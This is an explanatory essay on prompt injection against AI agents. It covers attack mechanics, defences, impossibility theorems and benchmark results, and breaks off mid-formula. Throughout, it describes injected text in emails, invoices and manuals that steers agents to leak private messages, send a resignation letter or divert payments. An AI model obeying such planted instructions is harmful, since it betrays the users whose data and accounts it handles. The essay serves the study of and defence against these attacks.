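# Will prompt injection be solved before AI agents are trusted with high-stakes work?

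## What prompt injection is and what would count as solving it in time

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An outsider puts instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them. In a chatbot, the usual result is a bad answer. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send email, run code or spend money, so the same attack can make it do those things for the outsider.

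Companies are giving agents more of these powers, sometimes with nobody approving each step. Informed people disagree about whether anyone will fix prompt injection before agents can take high-stakes, hard-to-reverse actions on their own. Much of the disagreement comes from what they mean by "fix", "high-stakes" and "before".

### One email, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's unread email, and one message, from a stranger, includes a sentence telling the agent to forward the user's private messages to an outside address. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, describes nearly the same case, except that the attacker wants tax documents.

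The agent's software first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool (here, one that reads the inbox) and its settings. Ordinary software carries out the call, fetches the twelve messages and adds them to the prompt. The model then processes the whole prompt as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words.

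Labels inside that sequence mark which text came from the developer, the user or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the labels set an order of authority, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and material from tools should inform the model but never command it. But a label only influences the model's prediction of what comes next and doesn't isolate the text it marks. Ye and colleagues found that the models they examined relied largely on how a passage sounded, so a stranger's text could gain a user's authority if it was written like a user's. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside a language model there are no "instructions" and no "data", only the next token.

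If all goes well, the model now writes the summary. If not, it writes a second tool call to email the stranger with the private messages attached. The mail software can't distinguish this call from one the user wanted, so it sends the messages. Nobody stole a password, and the mail program had no bug. One good run doesn't prove much, because these systems don't do exactly the same thing every time, as the software developer Simon Willison points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

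OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its own browser agent. One attack it found uses a planted email. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent sends the chief executive a letter of resignation in the user's name. OpenAI then used the attack to harden the agent.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The email case is *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in material that the agent will read during a task. In *direct* injection, the attacker writes to the model themselves. In the classic example, a translation service's developer prompts the model to translate whatever follows, and a customer submits text that makes it do something else.

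In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and tries to get round the maker's rules about what the model may produce. Willison (2024) devoted a post to distinguishing this from prompt injection. A developer who thinks prompt injection means coaxing embarrassing answers out of a chatbot will leave the problem to the vendor and ship a vulnerable email assistant. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* makes the same distinction by requiring a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. But Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's text impersonates a higher-ranking source, such as the developer. For agents with real powers, the indirect form matters most, because the victim is a user who may only have asked for a summary.

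Prompt injection was reported before it had that name. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) dates the first private report to May 2022, when the security company Preamble told OpenAI about "command injection". That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed publicly that a line of text could derail a translation prompt. A day later, Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He took it from SQL injection, an older attack in which text entered on a website runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, and Willison hoped for a similar fix for prompt injection. Within the week, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it. By April 2023, he thought such a separation was extremely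 difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They planted text where an application would later retrieve it and showed that this could take control of real products, including Microsoft's Bing chatbot. They also warned that the danger would grow as systems ran with less oversight.

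### Why the agent's powers matter as much as the deception

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the best-known rule of thumb for when an injected instruction can do damage. An agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (anything that neither the user nor the developer wrote or vouched for), and a way to send information out. The inbox agent has all three. Without a way to send information out, it might still follow the instructions in the stranger's email, but it couldn't leak the private messages.

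Removing an agent's ability to send data out is harder than it sounds. Willison notes that any web request can carry data to an attacker, even one that only loads an image. An agent with no email function can therefore still leak data.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent that deletes files or resigns on someone's behalf does harm without leaking anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the last item to include changing things. It advises that an agent working without human approval should have at most two of three properties in one session: it handles untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, liked the rule but objected that untrusted input plus the power to change things can hurt people even when no private data is involved. Meta changed the label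 on such pairs from "safe" to "lower risk". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the company Pillar Security, told a London trade conference in June 2026 that both rules were helpful heuristics but that attacks had already worked with only two of the properties present.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) puts the underlying idea most simply. An attacker needs a *source*, some way to influence the system, and a *sink*, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong hands. A rough formula follows:

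expected loss = number of attempts × chance that an attempt works × loss when it works

If attackers send a company's agents 10,000 malicious emails a year and one in a thousand works, ten attacks succeed. At $50 each, the company loses $500 and barely notices, but at $1 million each it loses $10 million, even though the success rate is the same. Better training of the model lowers the success rate. Limits on what the agent may do reduce the loss from each successful attack, and they still help when the training fails.

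### Three meanings of "solved"

**Solved by guarantee** means a proof that specified harms cannot occur, whatever the attacker writes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write, in a 2025 paper on agent design that Willison quotes, that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". A principled solution meets this requirement through the way the system is built, so it also holds against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Security engineers tend to want this because attackers can keep trying, and Willison calls 95% "very much a failing grade". If a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. After 50 tries the chance is about 92%. This calculation leaves out the fact that real attackers also learn from their failures.

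**Solved to a tolerable loss** means that attacks still succeed occasionally, but the losses are small enough to accept or insure. OpenAI has aimed at this standard for its browser agent. In a 2025 post, it called deterministic guarantees "challenging", said that prompt injection, much like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and promised to keep reducing the real-world risk. David C reasons similarly but concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model.

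**Solved on tests** means that attacks almost never succeed in evaluations. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) asked how Anthropic runs its own coding agent safely. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team promised to publish evaluations and said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Wu's statement is about known attacks, so it doesn't guarantee protection against unknown ones.

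A system can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose a customer-service agent that hands out refunds, an example OpenAI uses, is fooled by half the customers who tell it false stories, but the payment software blocks any refund above $20. These numbers are invented. The agent would do very badly on tests, but its losses may still be tolerable. The limit also guarantees that no refund exceeds $20, as long as nothing the agent writes can change it. That condition matters because Fogel describes cases in which an agent's own output changed the boundaries meant to contain it. Systems also often do well on tests and then fail against attackers who adapt. Willison reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences, though most had originally reported attack success near zero.

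### When autonomy is high-stakes

High-stakes autonomy is the power to take actions that could cause large, hard-to-reverse losses without a person approving each action. OpenAI's browser agent asks for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email, so it doesn't have high-stakes autonomy over those actions. If the user clicks "yes" without reading, though, the agent is in practice acting without a person's approval.

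A coding agent with production credentials can access the live systems that customers depend on. Slides from a UT Austin course list source code, secrets and external accounts among the things a coding agent puts at risk. Backups may restore a deleted database, but nobody can recall a leaked secret. This agent meets all three tests if no person approves each command, but not if it works on a disposable copy with no credentials.

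*A shopping agent with a spending limit* buys without asking, but the limit caps the loss and the buyer can return most goods. This is low-stakes for the user if the limit is low and covers a month's spending, not just each purchase. The limit protects only the user's money, though. Rijo describes tests of web agents in which an injected text quietly put a competing seller at a disadvantage while the shopper still got an acceptable recommendation.

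If a research agent reads only public material, the worst likely outcome is a misleading report, which a person can check before acting on it. If the agent has access to both the user's private files and the open web, its web requests can leak private data, even if its task is only to read. OpenAI's 2026 post includes an attack of this type, which outside researchers had reported in 2025. The attack sought an employee's name and address, and in testing it worked half the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research that day's email.

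### Questions that a forecaster could answer

"Will prompt injection be solved in time?" is too vague to bet on unless it specifies a standard, a domain and an observable event. The table gives one possible event for each combination of standard and domain. The thresholds are a matter of choice, but someone has to set them in advance.

| Standard | Coding agent with production credentials | Shopping agent | Research agent with private files |
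|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Independent reviewers confirm a proof that untrusted text cannot trigger a deletion, a release or a leak of secrets | Reviewers confirm that untrusted text cannot raise the spending limit or expose payment details | Reviewers confirm that private text cannot leave through any request |
| Tolerable loss | Insurers cover injection losses without demanding approval of each action | Injection costs sellers and card issuers less per dollar spent than ordinary card fraud | Confirmed leaks stay below a rate that the customer set beforehand |
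| Tests | Adapting attackers succeed in under 1% of scenarios within 100 attempts | The same, counting biased purchases as successes | The same, counting any leak as a success |

Each domain then needs a second date, when high-stakes autonomy becomes ordinary there. A reasonable marker is the day a widely used product makes such autonomy the default. Prompt injection is solved "in time" if the first date comes before the second.

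Some agents may already be trusted with high-stakes work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of its plans would start in a mode where an automatic classifier vets the agent's actions instead of a person approving each one. Nobody had offered a guarantee against prompt injection by then, so if solving the problem requires one, it came too late for any such session that held production credentials. If passing tests is enough, Anthropic could fairly reply that the fix came first, since the mode had gone through internal testing and outside attack exercises before it was switched on. It is unclear how many of those sessions held production credentials, because enterprise customers, who probably hold a large share of them, still had to opt in.

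Consumer agents are now trusted with almost as much. Rijo reports that in July 2026 Google released an agent that books travel and fills in forms without supervision. A month earlier, a benchmark had found that injections still often worked against other web agents. Whether a mistaken booking is high-stakes depends on the fare and the refund terms. In domains where a person still approves every payment or software release, agents have yet to be trusted with high-stakes work and prompt injection has yet to be solved.

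## Theoretical arguments for and against a principled solution

SQL injection, the database attack that gave prompt injection its name, has a principled fix. Suppose a shop's staff look up orders by typing a customer's surname, and the program pastes the surname between single quotation marks inside a database command. This works for Smith but not for O'Brien, because the database reads the apostrophe as the end of the surname and tries to run the rest as part of the command. An attacker can deliberately type an apostrophe followed by text that the database will run as part of the command.

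With a parameterised query, the program first sends the command with a placeholder for the surname. The database parses the command, working out its grammar and settling what to do, which is to find the orders whose surname column matches one value. When the surname arrives, the database compares it with the stored surnames but never parses it, so no surname can become a command, whatever characters it contains. Nobody has to recognise malicious input. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) likewise concludes that "detection lost and structure won" for several older flaws of this kind.

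A language model never reaches a point where its commands are fixed and all later input is only data. SQL's grammar lets a database identify which part of a query is code, but English has no grammar that separates instructions from information. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

The database fix protects the structure of the command but does nothing about a wrong value, a limit that matters a great deal for agents. If someone types another customer's surname, for example, the query still returns that customer's orders.

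### Instructions and data in one channel

The simplest argument against a fix inside the model is that the inbox agent's model reads the whole prompt as one sequence, and the role labels don't isolate the text they mark. An outsider can write anything in the part that should be data, so nobody can guarantee that the model will never treat data as an instruction.

A model that receives instructions and data in the same language won't necessarily confuse them. People receive both that way too, and they mostly cope. How well models cope has to be measured. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) report in *ASIDE* that an earlier study by Zverev and others found no model that separated the two reliably, and that neither better prompts nor extra training fixed this. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that only software outside the model can enforce the separation. The measurements support only the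 weaker conclusion that nobody had achieved it in models of the usual design, which can change.

### What no filter can decide

A developer might leave the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it that lets only harmless text through. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can do this perfectly if "harmless" depends on what the text would do. They rely on Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

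Suppose the property is "deletes the user's files". Someone can write a program that runs a calculation and deletes the files only if the calculation ends. To classify this program, the filter must determine whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can do this for every program. Models accept programs as input, along with step-by-step instructions that amount to programs, so no filter can correctly classify all such text by its effects.

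The theorem needs programs with unlimited memory and running time. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't strictly apply to prompts, which have a maximum length, or to real computers, which have finite memory. They offer another result that holds despite these limits. A user can ask a model to write its answer in a cipher that the user knows how to reverse. Any innocent-looking output might then be a forbidden one in disguise, so a censor can stop every disguised message only by blocking all output. This assumes that the model can carry out any such encoding and that the recipient can undo it. The attacker here is the user, as in jailbreaking, and the result covers only filters on what the model writes. For the inbox agent, it means that a filter on outgoing mail can't rule out that a bland paragraph contains the user's private messages in code.

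In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long showed that if a model can output any finite string, a perfect filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether each string breaks the policy. A policy that bans a list of phrases meets this condition, but one that bans programs that do harm does not. When the condition fails, every filter misjudges infinitely many strings, and a filter that blocks every forbidden string must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

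A filter can err on infinitely many strings and still err rarely, because those strings can have a tiny total probability. For any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some filter stops every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. But no single algorithm can produce such filters for all cases, and a low average error doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses the strings. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and does $1,000 of damage with each success, the expected loss is at least five cents per use, however rarely the filter errs for everyone else.

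Amer and colleagues also decline to extend their theorem to prompt injection. Their result about harmful messages requires a recipient that executes every encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. A stranger can mislead an agent that reads documents even if the agent doesn't meet those conditions.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove another impossibility result, about software that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. Such a wrapper can't do three things at once: change similar prompts in similar ways, leave safe prompts untouched, and make every output safe. If a series of safe prompts gets closer and closer to the danger threshold, the wrapper leaves each of them unchanged. Since its changes can't jump suddenly between similar prompts, it must leave the prompt at the threshold unchanged too.

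The proof assumes that small changes can lead from any prompt to any other, which is an idealisation of text. It first yields only a borderline case, and to get clearly unsafe outputs, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises near the threshold faster than the wrapper can reduce it. The theorem does not cover filters that reject a prompt outright, because rejection is a sudden jump, nor does it cover retraining the model, changing its design or checking its output. A developer can take the result as a reason not to rely on gentle rewriting alone.

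### Behaviour that training makes rare

Training can make a model much less likely to misbehave. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that this is not enough if any probability of misbehaviour remains. They treat the model as a mixture of two components:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone types a prompt. An attacker writes sentences that P₋ would be likelier to produce than P₊. Each sentence acts as evidence that the text comes from P₋, so the model's continuation shifts towards bad behaviour. If each sentence supplies at least β units of evidence on average, then a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

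(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Behaviour has a score from −1 to +1, and ε is how close the model's average score must come to the level that defines the bad component.

This is worrying because the number of sentences needed grows only logarithmically as the bad behaviour becomes rarer. For the Llama family of models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives about one to seven sentences. Making the bad behaviour a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences, even at the lowest β. In their experiment with a Llama 2 chat model, eliciting the bad behaviour took about three sentences, as the theory predicted.

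The theorem assumes that the mixture's bad component stays bad whatever the prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one as the prompt grows. Nobody knows how to extract these components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used specially trained models as stand-ins. If training removed a behaviour altogether, α would be zero and the theorem wouldn't apply. The attack must also grow in proportion to any well-behaved text the developer puts first, so a stranger with one short email in a long prompt may not have enough room.

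The theorem is harder to apply to agents. Forwarding private mail isn't bad behaviour in itself, since the user may ask for it, and a developer who trained its probability down to zero would have removed the feature. Training needs to eliminate forwarding on a stranger's instructions, and nobody has shown that this forms a separate component of the kind the theorem needs. The theorem gives good reason to expect that some successful prompts will survive training, but it doesn't prove this for injection or establish how hard those prompts would be for a real attacker to find.

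### Marking roles inside the model

If models lack a separate channel for data, researchers may be able to build one. A model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In an ordinary model, the word "forward" gets the same vector in the user's request as in a stranger's email. Zverev and colleagues propose a design, ASIDE, that rotates the vector by 90 degrees if the token belongs to the data. Software outside the model decides which tokens are data, so a stranger can't claim the user's role by typing a label.

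ASIDE was tested on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, trained on ordinary examples that contained no attacks. One test placed an unrelated instruction in either the instructions or the data, across 9,160 cases. A model scored well if it followed the unrelated instruction when it was in the instructions and ignored it when it was in the data. ASIDE raised the scores by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with the same models using ordinary markers. On one set of planted instructions, the average attack success rate per attempt fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another, it fell only from 45% to 36%, and one of the six models did slightly worse than before.

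The rotation caused the improvement. Giving the planted instructions ordinary vectors again made the model obey them almost twice as often. But an ASIDE model still sometimes obeyed instructions in the data, even though a simple classifier could read each token's role from its first layer with perfect accuracy. An attacker can't forge the mark, but the model can still follow instructions marked as data, whereas a database never parses the surname at all.

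A defender of this approach can reply that these were small models with no training against attacks, and that such training could build on the marks. That might greatly reduce the failures, but it wouldn't create a barrier like the database's. A design that let no data influence any action would have such a barrier, but the agent then couldn't respond to anything it read. Zverev and colleagues also tested only single exchanges in which everyone knows beforehand what counts as data. Agents often work for many steps, and the user may tell them halfway through to follow the instructions in a document.

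### Knowing whose wishes count

Human assistants have no special channel for letters from strangers, yet they rarely hand over the company's files when a stranger asks for them, because they know the writer has no authority. A model that understood this well enough might not need marked vectors either.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) offers some support for this hope. In 300 scenarios, a user let an agent handle a limited kind of request from a contact, who then asked for something outside that limit. With no earlier dealings to learn from, three leading models of early 2026 carried out 30% to 36% of these out-of-scope requests. After seeing some legitimate requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 7% and the other two about 24%. In a different set of scenarios, explicitly forbidding unapproved messages to outsiders also helped, eliminating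 violations by two models and cutting GPT-5.2's violation rate from 65% to 12%.

Training against injection doesn't automatically teach this understanding. The same researchers asked models only to summarise email, and included messages that falsely claimed that a reply was permitted. A Llama model sent a reply 54% of the time, and a version trained to resist injection did so 88% of the time. The second model may have learned to resist text that looks like an attack without learning what the user had authorised.

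An agent that understands an email perfectly may still be unable to tell whether its claims are true. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The claim may be true, or a fraudster may have written exactly the same email. If the agent has no way to check, it must pay with the same probability p in both cases. The fraud then succeeds with probability p and the honest claim fails with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to 1 however intelligent the agent is.

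This argument is general because it doesn't depend on how language models work, and it applies equally to a human clerk. Its force is limited because a clerk can phone the department head, and an agent can check a digital signature or ask its user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't establish that such indistinguishable cases always exist, since this depends on the checks available. They expect these cases to become more common as agents get more independence. An organisation can add checks where a false claim would be expensive and accept some fraud elsewhere, as it already does with its staff.

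### Rules outside the model

Ordinary software can block mail to any address that isn't on a list, regardless of why the model tried to send it. Amer and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind can be enforced exactly. A monitor that checks each action just before it happens can stop a program's first attempt to delete a file, even though a filter can't always determine from the program's text whether it will delete files.

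Someone must specify the forbidden actions, and the monitor must be able to detect and stop all of them. If a message the agent is allowed to send is harmful because of its meaning, the monitor has to solve the same undecidable problem as a filter.

Dongol (2026) proves a more specific guarantee in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. For example, an agent might look up its user's account number, then read and summarise a stranger's email. If the agent can also fetch web pages, an instruction injected through the email may make it put the account number in a web request. If the software permanently withdraws the web tool as soon as the agent opens the email, the model may still try to fetch the page, but the request fails.

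Dongol defines security by comparing the real agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same rules but never obeys untrusted content. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also have learned from the twin. A calendar assistant that sends its user's free hours to anyone who asks for a meeting can pass, because the user wanted that. Under this definition, a computer-checked proof shows that every plan is secure against such leaks if the agent loses every tool an injection could use no later than when it receives the first untrusted text. If the agent instead reads an untrusted email, looks up an account number and only then loses its tools, the model can leak the number before the tools are withdrawn.

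Human approval can fail for a similar reason. If the user approves "one reply", an injected instruction can make the agent use that approval to send a message containing private data. Approving the exact text prevents this, although an attacker who can measure how long the reply takes may still learn whether the private data matched the approved text.

The theorem covers only leaks, not other harms such as deleting files. It also assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Its most restrictive assumption is that a plan exists before the agent reads anything untrusted. The inbox agent has no such plan because its model picks each tool call as it goes. Since the twin follows the same rules as the agent, an agent whose rules forbid every action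 counts as secure.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) allow more flexible agents in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label for where it came from and whether it is secret, and every calculation passes the labels on to its result. They proved, again with a computer checking the proof, that changing a secret or untrusted input can't change the results that the labels protect, apart from whether the program finishes. The guarantee extends to agents that write and run their own code. A programmer can still decide to trust a value, but only with an explicit command that a reviewer can find.

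Their work also shows why such proofs are useful. CaMeL, a well-known earlier system, was sound in principle but didn't track labels everywhere. It could leak a secret through a variable that the program left unchanged. It also ran inside an ordinary retry loop that didn't track labels, so an attacker could learn one bit of a secret with each retry.

One objection is that somebody has to write the rules, and several systems give that job to a language model. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested how well 15 models, most of them small, did this. In three such systems, the rules let attacks through for 14, 13 and 11 of the 15 models, respectively. The programs that models wrote for CaMeL failed to run in up to 68% of cases. Larger models may do better, but these systems still need good judgement, to write the rules rather than to read the email.

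Xu and colleagues reply with a system that takes its security rules from the tools' own specifications, so no model has to write them. The agent chooses its consequential actions before it reads any results, and the user's request must name whoever or whatever each action affects. The drawback is that the agent can't pay an invoice whose account number appears only on the invoice.

These systems also need to assign the right labels at the start. Narisetty and colleagues point out that they usually trust whatever the user types. If the user pastes in a stranger's text, that text gets the user's label.

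### When the agent is supposed to act on what it reads

All of these proposals are easiest to apply when the user's request determines what the agent should do, but often it doesn't. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 41 published defences and judged that 34 couldn't support tasks in which the agent must decide what to do based on what it reads. They describe five kinds of task, and the table gives an everyday example of each.

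| What the agent must do | Example | What planted text can do | Whether a rule about actions helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a named tool | Check the bank balance | Make it transfer money instead | Yes, if the rule forbids transfers |
| Copy a value | Pay the account on an invoice | Substitute another account | Only with an independent list of valid accounts |
| Follow a condition | Cancel the event if rain is forecast | Supply a false forecast | No, since the user allowed both outcomes |
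| Compare or calculate | Order the cheapest part | Distort the comparison | It can cap the price but can't ensure the right choice |
| Follow a document | Install software as its manual directs | Add harmful steps to the manual | It can block steps outside a preset list |

Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on such tasks. Two that check the agent's actions almost eliminated tool switching and the abuse of documents that the user had told the agent to follow. They did little against false values, false conditions and distorted comparisons, because the resulting action looked legitimate. With one of them, the agent also completed fewer than three in ten tasks when there was no attack. All the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so false information might well mislead a current model less often. The action checks would still miss attacks that lead to legitimate-looking actions,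 whichever model the agent used.

Controlling which actions are possible is therefore a different achievement from controlling how the agent chooses among them. Let A be everything that the software still allows once the agent has read untrusted text. If the software works, then whatever the attacker writes:

loss ≤ the largest loss that any permitted course of action in A can cause

Suppose an agent may book one of three hotels that its user has approved, for at most $200. A false review can steer it to the worst hotel but can't make it spend $2,000 or send anyone the user's passport. The user may accept that risk. Now suppose a coding agent has to fix whatever a bug report describes and release the result. The set of permitted actions, A, now contains almost any change to the program, including disastrous ones, so the inequality still holds but doesn't rule out a disaster.

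Marking roles doesn't settle these cases. When a user tells an agent to follow a manual, the manual's text is data, but the user wants it treated as instructions. Good judgement helps more. A sensible agent would notice that a request for the payroll file doesn't belong in a printer manual, though it would not notice a plausible but false figure that it couldn't check.

Databases have the same difficulty. Parameterised queries can't protect a service that must run queries written by strangers, because the untrusted text is the command. Administrators instead limit what the stranger's account can read and change, and accept that the stranger decides what happens within those limits. Whether this kind of principled solution works for agents depends on the task. The agent must be allowed enough actions to do the job, but none whose misuse would cause intolerable harm. Finding such a set of actions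 is easy for a hotel booking, but nobody has shown how to do it for open-ended software work.

### What the arguments mean for each standard of "solved"

The one-channel argument and the theorems about filters count against any guarantee that relies on the model or on screening text. The result about rare behaviour does too, if the mixture it assumes describes real models. These arguments don't count against guarantees that ordinary software enforces, and proofs by Amer, Dongol and Garby and their colleagues show that such guarantees exist for specified harms. But those guarantees can't ensure that an agent chooses correctly when the choice depends on facts it can't check.

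The impossibility results do not rule out tolerable losses, because they do not estimate how often real attackers will succeed or how much each success will cost. The argument about forged claims is also relevant, because it shows where an organisation must either pay for checks or accept some fraud.

Role markings and better judgement could also bring attack success rates in tests close to zero, and no theorem here rules that out for a finite set of attacks. But Wolf and colleagues' formula implies that a few well-chosen sentences may be enough to trigger a behaviour too rare to appear in ordinary testing, so the test results depend heavily on whether the testers search for those sentences.

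## Tests with fixed attacks: what the benchmark trend shows

The simplest tests use a fixed set of attacks. They replay attacks that somebody prepared in advance, usually against other models, and count how many work, without searching for new ones. AI companies can rerun these tests cheaply on each new model, and the results have improved quickly. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 obeyed roughly one planted instruction in a thousand. How well that result predicts an agent's resistance to real attackers depends on where the attacks came from and which models they were written for.

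### How such a test is built and scored

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is a well-known early example. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fixed set of tasks with separate simulated tools for email, banking, calendars and shopping. In a banking case, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill. The tester plants instructions in the bill to send money to the attacker's account, lets the agent work, and then runs a program that checks the simulated bank to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether any money reached the attacker. Both checks are needed because an agent that refused to open bills would never lose money this way but would be useless.

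Testers have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues scored their own benchmark, INFUSE, in two ways. They used a program to look for evidence of harm, such as a request to the attacker's server or a change to a protected file, and a language model to judge from the record of each run whether the planted text had influenced what the agent did. The attack success rate was 15.4% by the first method and 19.6% by the second. If an agent starts to obey the planted text and then gets stuck, the attack can count as successful under the second method but not the first.

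They also have to decide how many attempts the attacker gets. A per-attempt rate is the share of single attacks that work. A rate "within 15 attempts" is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks on a scenario works, averaged over scenarios. The second rate is always at least as high as the first, and often several times higher, so a reported rate means little without the number of attempts.

### Why Anthropic changed benchmarks

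For several releases, Anthropic reported its models' results on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single attempt across 19 scenarios, and that their success rate was near zero even after 100 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company retired the benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the results barely distinguished one model from the next.

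A benchmark in this state is called saturated. Saturation is good news about the attacks in the benchmark, but it only loosely limits the remaining risk. If a model resists all 1,000 attacks in a test, its true failure rate against attacks of the same kind could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 successful attacks per 10,000 malicious emails.

Gray Swan built the replacement, its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, with several AI companies and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It grew out of a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. For the benchmark, participants attacked leading models in 28 new scenarios covering coding, software tools, and computer use, in which the agent operates a screen as a person would. Each attack was meant to make the agent do something irreversible, such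 as leak private data, destroy data, take over a system or move money. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models.

It later enlarged the set. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on a nearly identical set of 1,810. The table shows how often an attacker succeeds.

| Model | First set, 1 attempt | First set, within 15 | Larger set, 1 attempt | Larger set, within 15 |
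|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | – | – | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | – | – | – | 9.2% |

Comparisons within one set of attacks show real progress. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8, and less than a third as often against GPT-6 Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol. Joining the two sets into one trend line can mislead, because it would show Opus 5 getting worse. Attackers' success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between July and the later test, and against GPT-5.6 Sol from 20.0% to 27.0%, most likely because Gray Swan had added newer attacks.

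Comparing companies is even harder. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's special protections against injection. The other companies' models ran through the public endpoints that customers use, which may add safeguards. OpenAI's 8.5% is for a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. If anything, these differences make Anthropic's lead on this benchmark more impressive.

But the Claude results on the larger set don't purely measure the named models either. In 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests passed the work to the older Opus 4.8. This doesn't seem to have affected the score, since attackers succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that went to the older model and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. But the best score in the table is based on only those five successes, so the true rate could plausibly be a third as high or twice as high.

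A more serious problem is that nobody wrote these attacks for the newest models. Anthropic notes that models targeted in a Gray Swan competition usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because participants tailor their attacks to those models. It therefore leaves the targeted models out of its comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but the remaining models face only attacks designed for other models, whereas a criminal who wants to attack Fable 5.1 can practise on it.

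### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

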